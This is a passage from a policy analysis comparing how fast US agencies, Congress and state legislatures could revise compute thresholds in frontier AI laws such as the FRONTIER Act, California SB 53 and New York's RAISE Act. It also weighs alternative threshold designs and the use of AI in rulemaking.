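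Other bills stopped later in the process. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That week the House did pass a bill on how data centers affect energy costs. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the House then left early and did not plan to return until after the November election.

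On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to build in an emergency off switch. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request by objecting. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's worry that such an open-ended duty could extend to search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger, which Kennedy rejected as more delay. Paul's objection concerned which systems the bill covered, which a risk threshold is meant to determine.

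On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI risk management bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two other Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and IRS customer service, passed the Senate. Separate talks between the parties had stalled by then, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

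Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They are four votes short of ending a Senate debate and, if every member votes, 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of overriding a veto. A veto is a real possibility because the administration wants to keep regulation light, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute. Londono sees this as an opportunity for a narrow law, but the new majority hadn't settled who would write one. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

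If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. This record covers attempts to pass a first statute, which is harder than amending one number in an existing statute. But an amendment would face the same obstacles: objections from individual senators, a short calendar and competition for floor time.

### The states have been faster

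Three states have enacted laws on frontier AI, while Congress has enacted none.

| Bill | Introduced | Passed | Governor's decision | In force | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | August 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never | An agency (operations, from 2027); the Legislature (cost) |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Signed, 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | The Legislature, after an agency's yearly advice |
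| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | Signed, 19 December 2025 | Replaced by the 2026 amendments | See next row |
| RAISE Act amendments | 6 January 2026 | 11 March 2026 | Signed, 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The Legislature; the agency's power is doubtful |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–2026 session | May 2026 | Signed, 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Ordinarily the Legislature |

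California legislated again quickly after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Critics had complained that SB 1047's threshold could become obsolete, catching routine work while missing efficient small models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final version partly addressed this by giving an agency power over the operations threshold. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) explains that Newsom still vetoed the bill over concerns that it was too broad and did not focus enough on risk.

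Counting from its introduction, SB 53 took 265 days to get the governor's signature and 359 days to take effect, according to AGORA's dates. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, added its core provisions, the duties to publish safety plans, only in July 2025, less than three months before Governor Newsom signed it.

In New York, the slowest stage was the governor's review. The governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and Kathy Hochul often uses the time to negotiate changes, which the legislature then passes as a "chapter amendment", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Hochul held the RAISE Act for about six months. She wrote that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and signed it after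 legislators agreed to clarify it.

The amendment that followed is the best evidence so far of how fast a legislature can revise a frontier AI statute. It repealed and replaced the whole article, and aligned some of the definitions that determine who is covered with California's. Legislators introduced it on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, 80 days later. The fastest lawful notice-and-comment rulemaking takes 74 days. Neither figure includes preparation, which in New York meant months of negotiation. The new text does not bind anyone until 1 January 2027, almost a year after its introduction.

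New York also gave a new state office power to write rules, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes as a power to implement the act "as needed". This would plainly cover the details of a report. It is much less clear whether the office could replace a number set in the statute itself, and a developer newly covered by a lower threshold would have good reason to ask a court to decide.

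Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill was modeled on the laws in the other two states but added a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in the country. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and that power does not extend to rewriting its definitions, so a new threshold would ordinarily take another bill.

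States also pass a larger share of their AI bills than Congress passes of all its bills. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 state AI bills signed in 2025, or 21% of those active. A Stanford report cited in Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counted 150, probably because the two define an AI bill differently. Most states have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule, and many have short sessions with firm deadlines that force decisions.

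### How long a routine update would take in California

Of the three states, only California is known to have set up a regular process for revisiting its definitions. The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Suppose the first report recommends a lower compute threshold. A legislator introduces a bill early in 2027, the governor signs it by October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028, the usual date for new California laws. In the year between the recommendation and the update, AI task horizons would grow eightfold at METR's recent rate. If the threshold stops tracking the risk just after a report, and legislators wait for the next one, the update would take almost two years and task horizons would grow close to 64-fold. The Legislature doesn't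 have to wait for a report, and with a two-thirds vote it can make a law effective immediately, so it could update the threshold within a few months if nearly everyone agreed.

The first report will come 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53. Some of the law's gaps were visible from the start. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's threshold, although government tests had shown them to be far easier to hijack than similar American models.

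A year from recommendation to effect is about as long as a typical federal rule takes to go from proposal to final version. But the fairest comparison is with a California agency, and state agencies can move faster. They must allow 45 days for comments, and a state law office then has 30 working days to review the rule. An agency with a draft ready could finish in about four months. Delegation would therefore save months rather than years in California, and the threshold would be easier to challenge in court than one in a statute.

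The three states also limit the threshold's importance, because crossing it mainly requires a developer to publish and report information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes a related case for SB 53, arguing that the law should first produce evidence because acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting leaves society exposed. Both arguments are persuasive about the duties, since a developer can update its own safety plan without waiting for a new law. But the threshold still determines who has to publish a plan, and a developer below it may reveal very little about a dangerous model.

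Congress could also remove the states' advantage in speed by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would override parts of all three state laws. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a group that supports AI regulation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a ceiling. If the act passed as it stands, officials could not lower its compute threshold and the states could not require reports from developers below it. Only Congress, the slowest of the bodies involved, could then extend the requirements to efficient models that fall below the threshold.

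### Speed depends on attention

A defender of statutes can argue that averages are the wrong measure, because Congress acts extremely fast in a crisis even though it is slow when little is at stake. An ordinary rule, by contrast, takes at least 74 days however urgent the problem is, and more than eight months if the White House uses its full time for both reviews. On this view, Congress would lower an AI threshold within weeks if a dangerous model made it necessary.

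The crisis laws show that Congress can act quickly, which weakens the claim that agencies are always faster. Agencies can also act quickly in an emergency, but unlike Congress, they have to justify it by persuading a court that they had good cause to skip public comment.

The events of September 2026 suggest that public alarm may not be enough to make Congress act quickly on AI. Public attention was very high after the Anthropic researcher's resignation and the companies' disclosures about their AI agents. Congress still passed no safety law, because members disagreed about the remedy and, in some cases, about whether there was an emergency. Trump had called the safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. A financial panic or a pandemic makes agreement easier because it does visible damage every day that Congress waits, but an AI threshold is supposed to work before the damage happens.

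Attention helps even less with routine updates. By the Treasury's count, Congress has raised, extended or redefined the federal debt limit 78 times since 1960, because the government would default if it didn't. But the federal minimum wage, which a 2007 law raised in steps to $7.25 an hour by July 2009, was still at that level 16 years later, although consumer prices had risen by about 50%. At the recent rate measured by METR, AI task horizons grow by 50% in about ten weeks.

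An outdated AI threshold is more like the minimum wage than the debt limit, because no deadline forces Congress to update it. Companies will lobby for a change if the threshold covers too many models, but if it misses dangerous ones, their developers benefit from the delay, and the public may not notice until a model does serious harm.

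## One AI threshold revised by each route

An agency with full power over a 10^26 threshold would probably revise it about twice as fast as Congress but more slowly than a state legislature. That estimate depends on several guesses, and neither of the two federal schemes so far fits it well. Under the first, an agency had broad power for 448 days and never finished its rule. The second, the FRONTIER Act, would let an agency move the threshold in only one direction.

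### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, safety test results and security measures for model weights. Commerce also had to define which models were covered, after consulting three other departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". Until Commerce issued its first definition, the threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

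| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---:|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order with its provisional threshold | 0 |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS sends AI companies a mandatory survey | 88 |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS proposes a rule requiring quarterly reports | 317 |
| 11 October 2024 | Comment period ends | 347 |
| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump revokes the order | 448 |

BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge, met the 90-day deadline because it didn't need a rule to do so. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the President demand information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Bullock (2024) writes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that agencies had mostly used this power for one-off studies, including one of the AI industry in 1994. The proposed rule would have made the reporting permanent.

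The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the 10^26 threshold. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that almost no model in use had taken 10^26 operations to train. The 10^26 threshold was not yet out of date, so this episode doesn't show how quickly BIS could correct it. BIS proposed changing only the networking speed that identifies a large computing cluster, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

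Procedure accounts for at most about half of the 448-day delay. Public comment took 30 days. If BIS spent all the time from then until the revocation answering comments, notice and comment took 131 days in total. The rule was significant, so OIRA also had to review the proposal before publication, which could have taken another 90 days without an extension. That leaves at least 227 days before the proposal for work such as drafting and consulting other departments. An interim final rule would have needed most of that work too.

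But procedure mattered more because the proposal came so late. If BIS had answered the comments in two weeks and sent the final rule to OIRA on 25 October, a full 90-day review would have ended on 23 January 2025, three days after the new President took office.

Opposition from developers doesn't seem to have caused the delay. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on how the government used the information, but neither objected to mandatory reporting. Bullock thought a lawsuit unlikely and expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to CounselStack's copy of the U.S. Code. A later order, published in the Federal Register on 31 January, required officials to review everything the government had done under the old one. AGORA's *Establishment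 of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule only as a proposal.

A faster procedure might not have saved it. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule five days before the revocation, and the new administration still dropped that rule in May, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports.

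### What section 3 of the FRONTIER Act allows

Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, said Congress must ensure the regulatory framework "keeps pace" with AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Section 3 of the bill, which sets out the rulemaking powers, would make that difficult.

The bill requires every regulation under the Act to follow section 553 of the APA. The office of Representative Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, calls this "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". Section 553 includes a good-cause exception, so interim final rules would still be possible in principle.

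The agency's first three rules would be due within 180 days of enactment. They would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, govern the licensing of independent verification organizations, and define which changes to a model or framework trigger further duties. An agency with its drafts ready needs about 44 days from proposal to final publication. Two full OIRA reviews would bring that to 224 days, so the agency could miss the 180-day deadline even if it worked without delay.

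It would not have its drafts ready, either. The official responsible would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that the U.S. House bill creates in its definitions. The bill authorizes no money for the new office except fees to cover the cost of registering developers, and it sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

A late framework rule would do limited harm, because large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment anyway. A late licensing rule would matter more, because the very largest developers would not have to hire an outside assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. Each month of delay in licensing could therefore postpone outside assessment by a month.

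Subsection (f) contains the increase-only power and the 180-day wait. The power also covers the revenue and spending thresholds that identify the largest developers. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. The bill requires a yearly review of the framework rules, evidently because its drafters expected the rules to go out of date faster than the thresholds.

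The criteria for setting the thresholds fit this power badly. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, so an Under Secretary who applied the criteria could conclude that it should be lowered, which the law doesn't allow anyone in the department to do.

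Lowering the threshold below 10^26 would take a new act of Congress. Congress would have written that number into the Act's definition of a frontier model, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulation generally cannot override a statutory definition. The bill lets the Under Secretary only raise the number, and the two-year review covers only whether an increase is warranted. The Under Secretary could argue that the criteria imply a power to lower it, but the argument would be weak, and since *Loper Bright* the department could not count on courts to defer to that reading.

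It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase that turned out to be a mistake. The bill allows increases to the quantity "specified in" section 2, which is 10^26. A regulation that cut the threshold from 10^27 to 5 × 10^26 would still leave it above the statutory figure, so the text may allow this, but a developer could argue that a cut is not an increase. The clause also mistakenly refers to lettered subsections of section 2, where the definitions are numbered. Congress could fix both problems in a few words before passing the bill.

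### SB 1047's power to lower the threshold

California's vetoed SB 1047 appeared to delegate more, because from 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have raised or lowered the training-compute threshold.

But the agency could not have changed the bill's $100 million minimum training cost. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations cost more than that at 2024 prices. A model trained with a tenth of the computation would probably have cost well under $100 million, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have added few or no models. In practice, the agency could have done little except raise the threshold, much like the Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act.

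A separate threshold for fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer trains further) worked the same way. The agency could have changed the number of operations, initially 3 × 10^25, but not the $10 million minimum cost.

Biden's order gave Commerce much more freedom. The department could choose the whole "set of technical conditions" and so replace operations with a better measure. Of the three schemes, only this one would have let an agency lower the threshold with much effect. It was also the easiest to cancel, because a new President could revoke it with a signature.

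### Five routes to a new number

Suppose the 10^26 threshold no longer tracks the risk and officials know it. The first two routes below assume a federal statute that lets an agency raise or lower the threshold with no special waiting period. The third follows the FRONTIER Act as written, so it can only raise the threshold. The "shortest" time is the legal minimum or, where the law sets none, the time taken in a fast past case.

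| Route | Shortest, days | Doublings | Typical, days | Doublings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary rule | 74 | 0.6 | 431 | 3.5 |
| Interim final rule | 60 | 0.5 | 90 | 0.7 |
| FRONTIER Act rule (increase only) | 224 | 1.8 | 581 | 4.8 |
| State statute | 80 | 0.7 | 360 | 3.0 |
| Federal statute | 50 | 0.4 | 1,278 | 10.5 |

The doublings use METR's recent doubling time of four months. At the longer-run rate of seven months, each figure would be four-sevenths as large.

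The Cato Institute found that an ordinary rule takes a median of 401 days to go from its first agenda listing to a final rule. A final rule usually takes effect 30 days later, but the FRONTIER Act would require a wait of at least 180 days. The typical total would then be at least 581 days, or about 19 months, during which AI task horizons would grow about 27-fold.

Interim rules have no comparable median. The drone registration rule and the vaccine rule for health facilities each took about two months, the truck engine penalties about three, and the 2022 chip controls about nine. Three months is a reasonable guess for an agency that already has a method for choosing the threshold.

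The state figures come from New York's RAISE Act amendments. The shorter one runs to the governor's signature and the longer one to the date the amendments take effect. A state could match the shorter figure only if its law took effect on signature.

Congress is the hardest to estimate. The 50 days are those of the TikTok law, though pandemic relief took only eight. For the typical case, suppose that the amendment has to go into the annual defense bill and has a chance *p* of getting in each year. The next bill is six months away on average, and each failure adds 12 months, so the expected wait is

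6 + 12 × (1 − *p*)/*p* = 12/*p* − 6 months.

If the amendment has a one in four chance each year, the expected wait is 42 months.

The choice of route hardly matters when everyone involved wants to act quickly. Every route's shortest time is under one doubling except the FRONTIER Act's, which is longer only because Congress would have written the 180-day wait into the law. The routes' typical times differ much more.

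Litigation narrows some of the differences between the routes. The next table adds the expected litigation delays estimated earlier, which are 1.2 months for raising the threshold and 6.3 months for lowering it with explicit authority. An interim rule that lowers the threshold gets 14.4 months, the estimate for a rule with doubtful authority, because the agency would also have to persuade a court that there was an emergency. The statutes get no litigation delay, which somewhat understates how long they would take.

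| Route | Typical, months | Litigation, months | Total, months | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| State statute | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Interim final rule, lowering | 3.0 | 14.4 | 17.4 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| FRONTIER Act rule, raising | 19.1 | 1.2 | 20.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary rule, lowering | 14.2 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Federal statute | 42.0 | 0 | 42.0 | 10.5 | 6.0 |

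An interim rule is about 11 months faster than an ordinary one before litigation, but only three months faster after it. An agency facing an urgent danger should probably still choose the interim rule. On these guesses, an interim rule has a 62.5% chance of avoiding suspension by a court, in which case the lower threshold applies from the third month. An ordinary rule has an 85% chance of avoiding suspension, but developers would not have to follow it until the fifteenth month, by which time task horizons would have grown about 12-fold at the faster rate.

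The ordinary rule takes about half as long as the federal statute, which supports the claim that agencies are faster than Congress. But task horizons would grow about 35-fold before the new threshold applied, or more than sevenfold at the slower growth rate.

### Which assumptions matter

The doubling time doesn't affect the ranking, because it scales every route equally, but it does change how much task horizons grow during the gap between routes. The ordinary rule takes 21.5 months less than the federal statute, and in that time task horizons would grow about 41-fold at the faster rate and about eightfold at the slower one. Time spent noticing the problem doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every route. Six extra months would add 1.5 doublings to each at the faster rate.

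The chance that an administration abandons the rule reduces the agency's lead over Congress. The 401-day median leaves out unfinished rules, so Commerce's 2024 proposal would not have affected it. If one rule in eight fails, as at the Interior Department, and each failure adds four years, the average time for an ordinary rule would rise by six months to 26.5 months, still much shorter than for the federal statute.

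A statute can be faster than an ordinary rule if Congress is likely enough to pass it. With an even chance of passage each year, the expected wait for a statute falls from 42 months to 18, which is less than the total time for an ordinary rule. The two routes take equally long when the annual chance is about 45%. If Public Citizen's mean of 2.4 years for a rule replaces Cato's median, an ordinary rule takes about 36 months, and a statute matches it with only a 29% chance each year. If Congress would routinely approve a technical update, there is little reason to delegate for speed alone.

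The states' lead is not secure either, because their 360 days start only when a legislator introduces a bill. Six months of preparation beforehand would make a state statute slightly slower than the interim rule. If California legislators waited for the next annual recommendation, their update could take almost two years, longer than any agency route in the table.

The speed of an interim rule depends most on the courts. If the chances of a suspension and of a final loss were both 70%, the expected litigation delay would rise to almost 19 months, making the interim rule slower on average than the ordinary one.

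The FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait also affects the ranking. Without it, an increase could take effect on publication, and the total would fall from 20.3 months to 14.4, faster than the interim rule. A long wait makes more sense for a lower threshold, because newly covered developers need time to prepare. If Congress let the Under Secretary lower the threshold but kept the wait, lowering it would take about 25 months.

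If the threshold is too high, amending the federal statute would be the only way to lower it under the bill as written, because section 9 would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. The expected wait for an amendment would be 42 months, or 18 if it had an even chance of passing each year.

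## Rules designed to need fewer or faster revisions

An agency following the ordinary procedure would take an estimated 20 months or so to lower a compute threshold. Lawmakers could make that delay matter less by writing rules that stay accurate for longer, but such rules tend to be hard to measure or easy to avoid. Removing steps could shorten the delay, though it would do little about political disagreement and lawsuits.

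### Standards and capability tests

A law can avoid numerical thresholds by setting a broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe. Such a standard doesn't need updating, and it covers small models that turn out to be dangerous. But it leaves developers unsure of their duties until courts rule. Agencies may fill the gap with guidance, but Dickinson warns that relying on guidance makes regulators less transparent and accountable.

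A definition based on capability is more specific. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. As algorithms improved, the law would have covered efficient models without revision. Legislators later replaced this test with the $100 million minimum cost, which could only exclude models.

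Under the SB 1047 wording, developers had to forecast capability because nobody can measure it before training, and two honest developers could reach different answers. An agency could help by publishing the equivalent amount of computation each year, but developers could challenge its figure unless the statute clearly authorized the agency to set one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer who has duties only after finding a dangerous capability has a reason not to look for one. Outside testing would reduce that incentive, though somebody would have to keep replacing tests that had become too easy for newer models.

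### Thresholds that move on their own

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a threshold tied to the largest model so far. For example, a regulator could announce that for the next three months the law covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used to train the largest existing one. The median projection is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A fixed 10^26 threshold would cover about 34 new models in 2028. The Center for Data Innovation notes that European law already defines its top category by reference to the most advanced models and lets the European Commission amend the computation threshold.

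Congress could instead write a formula that lowers the threshold as algorithms improve. The table compares these designs over two years. It assumes that the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^26 operations and grows fivefold a year, and that the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months. The last column gives the computation a developer would need today to match a model trained right at the later threshold.

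| Design | Threshold now | Threshold in two years | Equivalent today |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Halves every eight months | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| One-tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 10^28 |

The relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it does not keep the level of danger steady. In two years it would exempt models equivalent to a training run 20 times the size of today's largest known one. The threshold suits duties meant to uncover unfamiliar risks in the newest models, but it is a poor way to catch a known danger that becomes cheaper to produce every year, such as the ability to break into hardened networks.

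The falling threshold handles known dangers better, even with an imperfect forecast. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, faster than the formula assumes, the threshold would be four times too high after four years, while a fixed one would be 256 times too high. But the falling threshold would cover more and more ordinary models. The median projection is that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) suggest exemptions that could ease this burden, such as one for a model that has not contributed to a specific risk after months of use.

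A formula also has to track the right quantity. SB 1047 would have automatically raised its dollar minimums with inflation while computation was getting cheaper, so large models would have fallen outside the law's coverage faster than with no adjustment.

Another option is to cover models only until regulators understand them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this to chemical regulation, in which the EPA keeps a list of known substances and treats anything else as new. LawAI draws a parallel with generic drugs, which get a less rigorous review if the manufacturer shows that they are similar enough to an approved drug. Regulators could stop covering familiar models without writing a new rule, but an official would have to decide when each one was familiar enough.

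### Duties on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this trigger to need fewer updates because the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and because legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. It also avoids disputes about when an altered model counts as new, since a company can report on all its models at regular intervals.

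A developer might try to evade the rules by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

They respond less well to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. They accept that regulating the largest companies might then be inadequate, and admit they have no very good way to regulate the rest. A high compute threshold leaves the same gap. A spending trigger would keep the law from covering dozens of ordinary companies, but it would miss a cheap model that is good at hacking. Weil and colleagues prefer compute thresholds for now, combined with other tests, partly because the risks come from the models themselves and because the companies that make them vary so much.

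### Faster procedures and broader powers

Congress could shorten public comment for a named threshold, or waive it so that the agency no longer had to prove good cause. On the earlier estimates, an interim rule takes three months to issue, and explicit authority reduces the expected litigation delay from 14.4 months to 6.3. The total would be 9.3 months, less than half the time for an ordinary rule. At METR's recent rate, AI task horizons would grow about fivefold in that time, compared with 35-fold over the course of an ordinary rule.

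Updating a rule quickly does not help if the agency lacks the power to make the right change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends mechanisms for replacing a metric as well as updating its value, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise the value. Weil and colleagues suggest a purpose clause to stop an agency from stretching a broad power. The clause could, for example, limit updates to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk.

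Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the agency does nothing. A provisional number, like those in Joe Biden's executive order and SB 1047, prevents a gap in the law but removes much of the pressure on the agency to act.

A better default would combine a yearly review with the falling formula. The threshold would drop on a fixed date, even if the agency did nothing, unless the agency had published reasons for a different number. Developers would also find the default harder to challenge than an agency rule, because they could not argue that Congress had explained its choice badly. If algorithmic progress stalled, however, the threshold would keep falling without justification, so the statute would need to set a minimum below which only the agency could lower it.

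### Private verifiers

A law can also leave the testing methods to licensed private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would. The statute would define the dangers, and each verifier would decide how to test for them. When developers found a new way to make models more capable, a verifier could change its tests in days without a rulemaking.

This speeds up changes to the tests, but not to the threshold that determines whose models get tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, says its audit process should work with various thresholds, but recommends that any threshold in law be open to change.

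Verifiers also have a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them, since a lenient verifier may win more business. The government would have to check their work and withdraw licenses from poor performers, which takes expertise and time. There is little experience to judge by, and the audits that Illinois requires do not start until 2028.

### Using AI to write rules and sort comments

Federal agencies have begun to use AI to speed up rulemaking. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative, claimed in slides from July 2025 that AI would cut the staff hours needed for deregulation by 93%, according to The Daily Beast. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that DOGE told the housing department its SweetREX tool could review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours instead of 36. A former Labor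 Department employee called DOGE's assumptions "wildly incorrect" because the review often took weeks, even for urgent rules. If so, the tool could save more time than DOGE claimed, but DOGE apparently didn't know how long the work took. It is unclear whether the housing department changed any rules because of the tool.

The Transportation Department demonstrated Google's Gemini to its staff in December 2025. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, with Gemini writing the text in 20 minutes, according to ProPublica. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. But the sample proposal that Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

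Other uses of AI are more modest. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, and the Transportation Department plans to use it to sort comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments and cut them up for sorting. He says AI now sorts them quickly and "rather effectively" in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

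AI can shorten research, drafting and comment analysis, which take up much of the time in a slow rulemaking, but it cannot shorten the waiting periods. Even if AI did all the writing instantly, a 30-day comment period, two full OIRA reviews and the 30-day wait before the rule takes effect would add up to 240 days. Task horizons would grow about fourfold in that time at METR's recent rate. AI would therefore help most if Congress had already removed some of those waiting periods.

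AI cannot settle a political dispute either. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, written for Public Citizen, Skerry identifies corporate and political opposition as the main obstacle to finishing rules. That fits the record on drones, cyber incident reports and chip exports. AI also helps opponents of rules. Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

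Skerry also argues that checking an AI-written record would probably take longer than having experts prepare one. This seems too pessimistic for a revision that changes one number, and Skerry's comparison of AI to a phone's predictive text badly understates what current models can do. Ascher (2026) argues more persuasively in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies should use AI only as fast as their staff can check its work. The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so it has fewer people to do that checking.

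If AI overlooks a significant comment, the agency may fail to answer it, and a court could strike down the rule. Ascher suggests testing the tools on past rulemakings, where staff already know what the comments contained. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem note that an agency may not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, but it cannot be sure which factors influenced a commercial model. Standard purchasing rules also make it hard to demand details of the model's training. They report that housing department staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with SweetREX, which makes it harder for the agency to argue that people made the decisions.

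These warnings are predictions, but even a moderate legal risk could offset the time saved. Under the earlier formula, with a 75% chance of a lawsuit and a two-year case, if using AI raised the chance of a stay from 20% to about 37%, the added expected delay would offset three months saved in drafting. An agency would be safer using AI to sort comments and prepare drafts than using it to choose the threshold.

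### Accountability, accuracy and predictability

Faster revision also gives more power to whoever runs the agency. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reports critics' concerns that skipping comment removes safeguards against arbitrary and ineffective decisions. A statute that let officials lower an AI threshold in a week could let their successors raise it just as quickly. Purpose clauses and limits on the size of each change would help, but they would restrict an agency with a good reason for a large change.

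Weil and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates make it harder for companies to plan, and recommend regular reviews with consistent timelines. A formula published years ahead would be even more predictable than regular reviews, and probably more predictable than waiting for Congress to act.

The accuracy objection is more serious for raising a threshold than for lowering one. An agency that lowers a threshold too far imposes unnecessary costs, but it can correct the mistake within months. If it raises the threshold too far, a developer may release a dangerous model that anyone can download, and no later rule can recall every copy. Congress could therefore let agencies lower thresholds quickly and take comments afterwards, but require comments before any increase. The APA's waiting period currently favors increases, since an agency can waive it for a rule that relieves a restriction.
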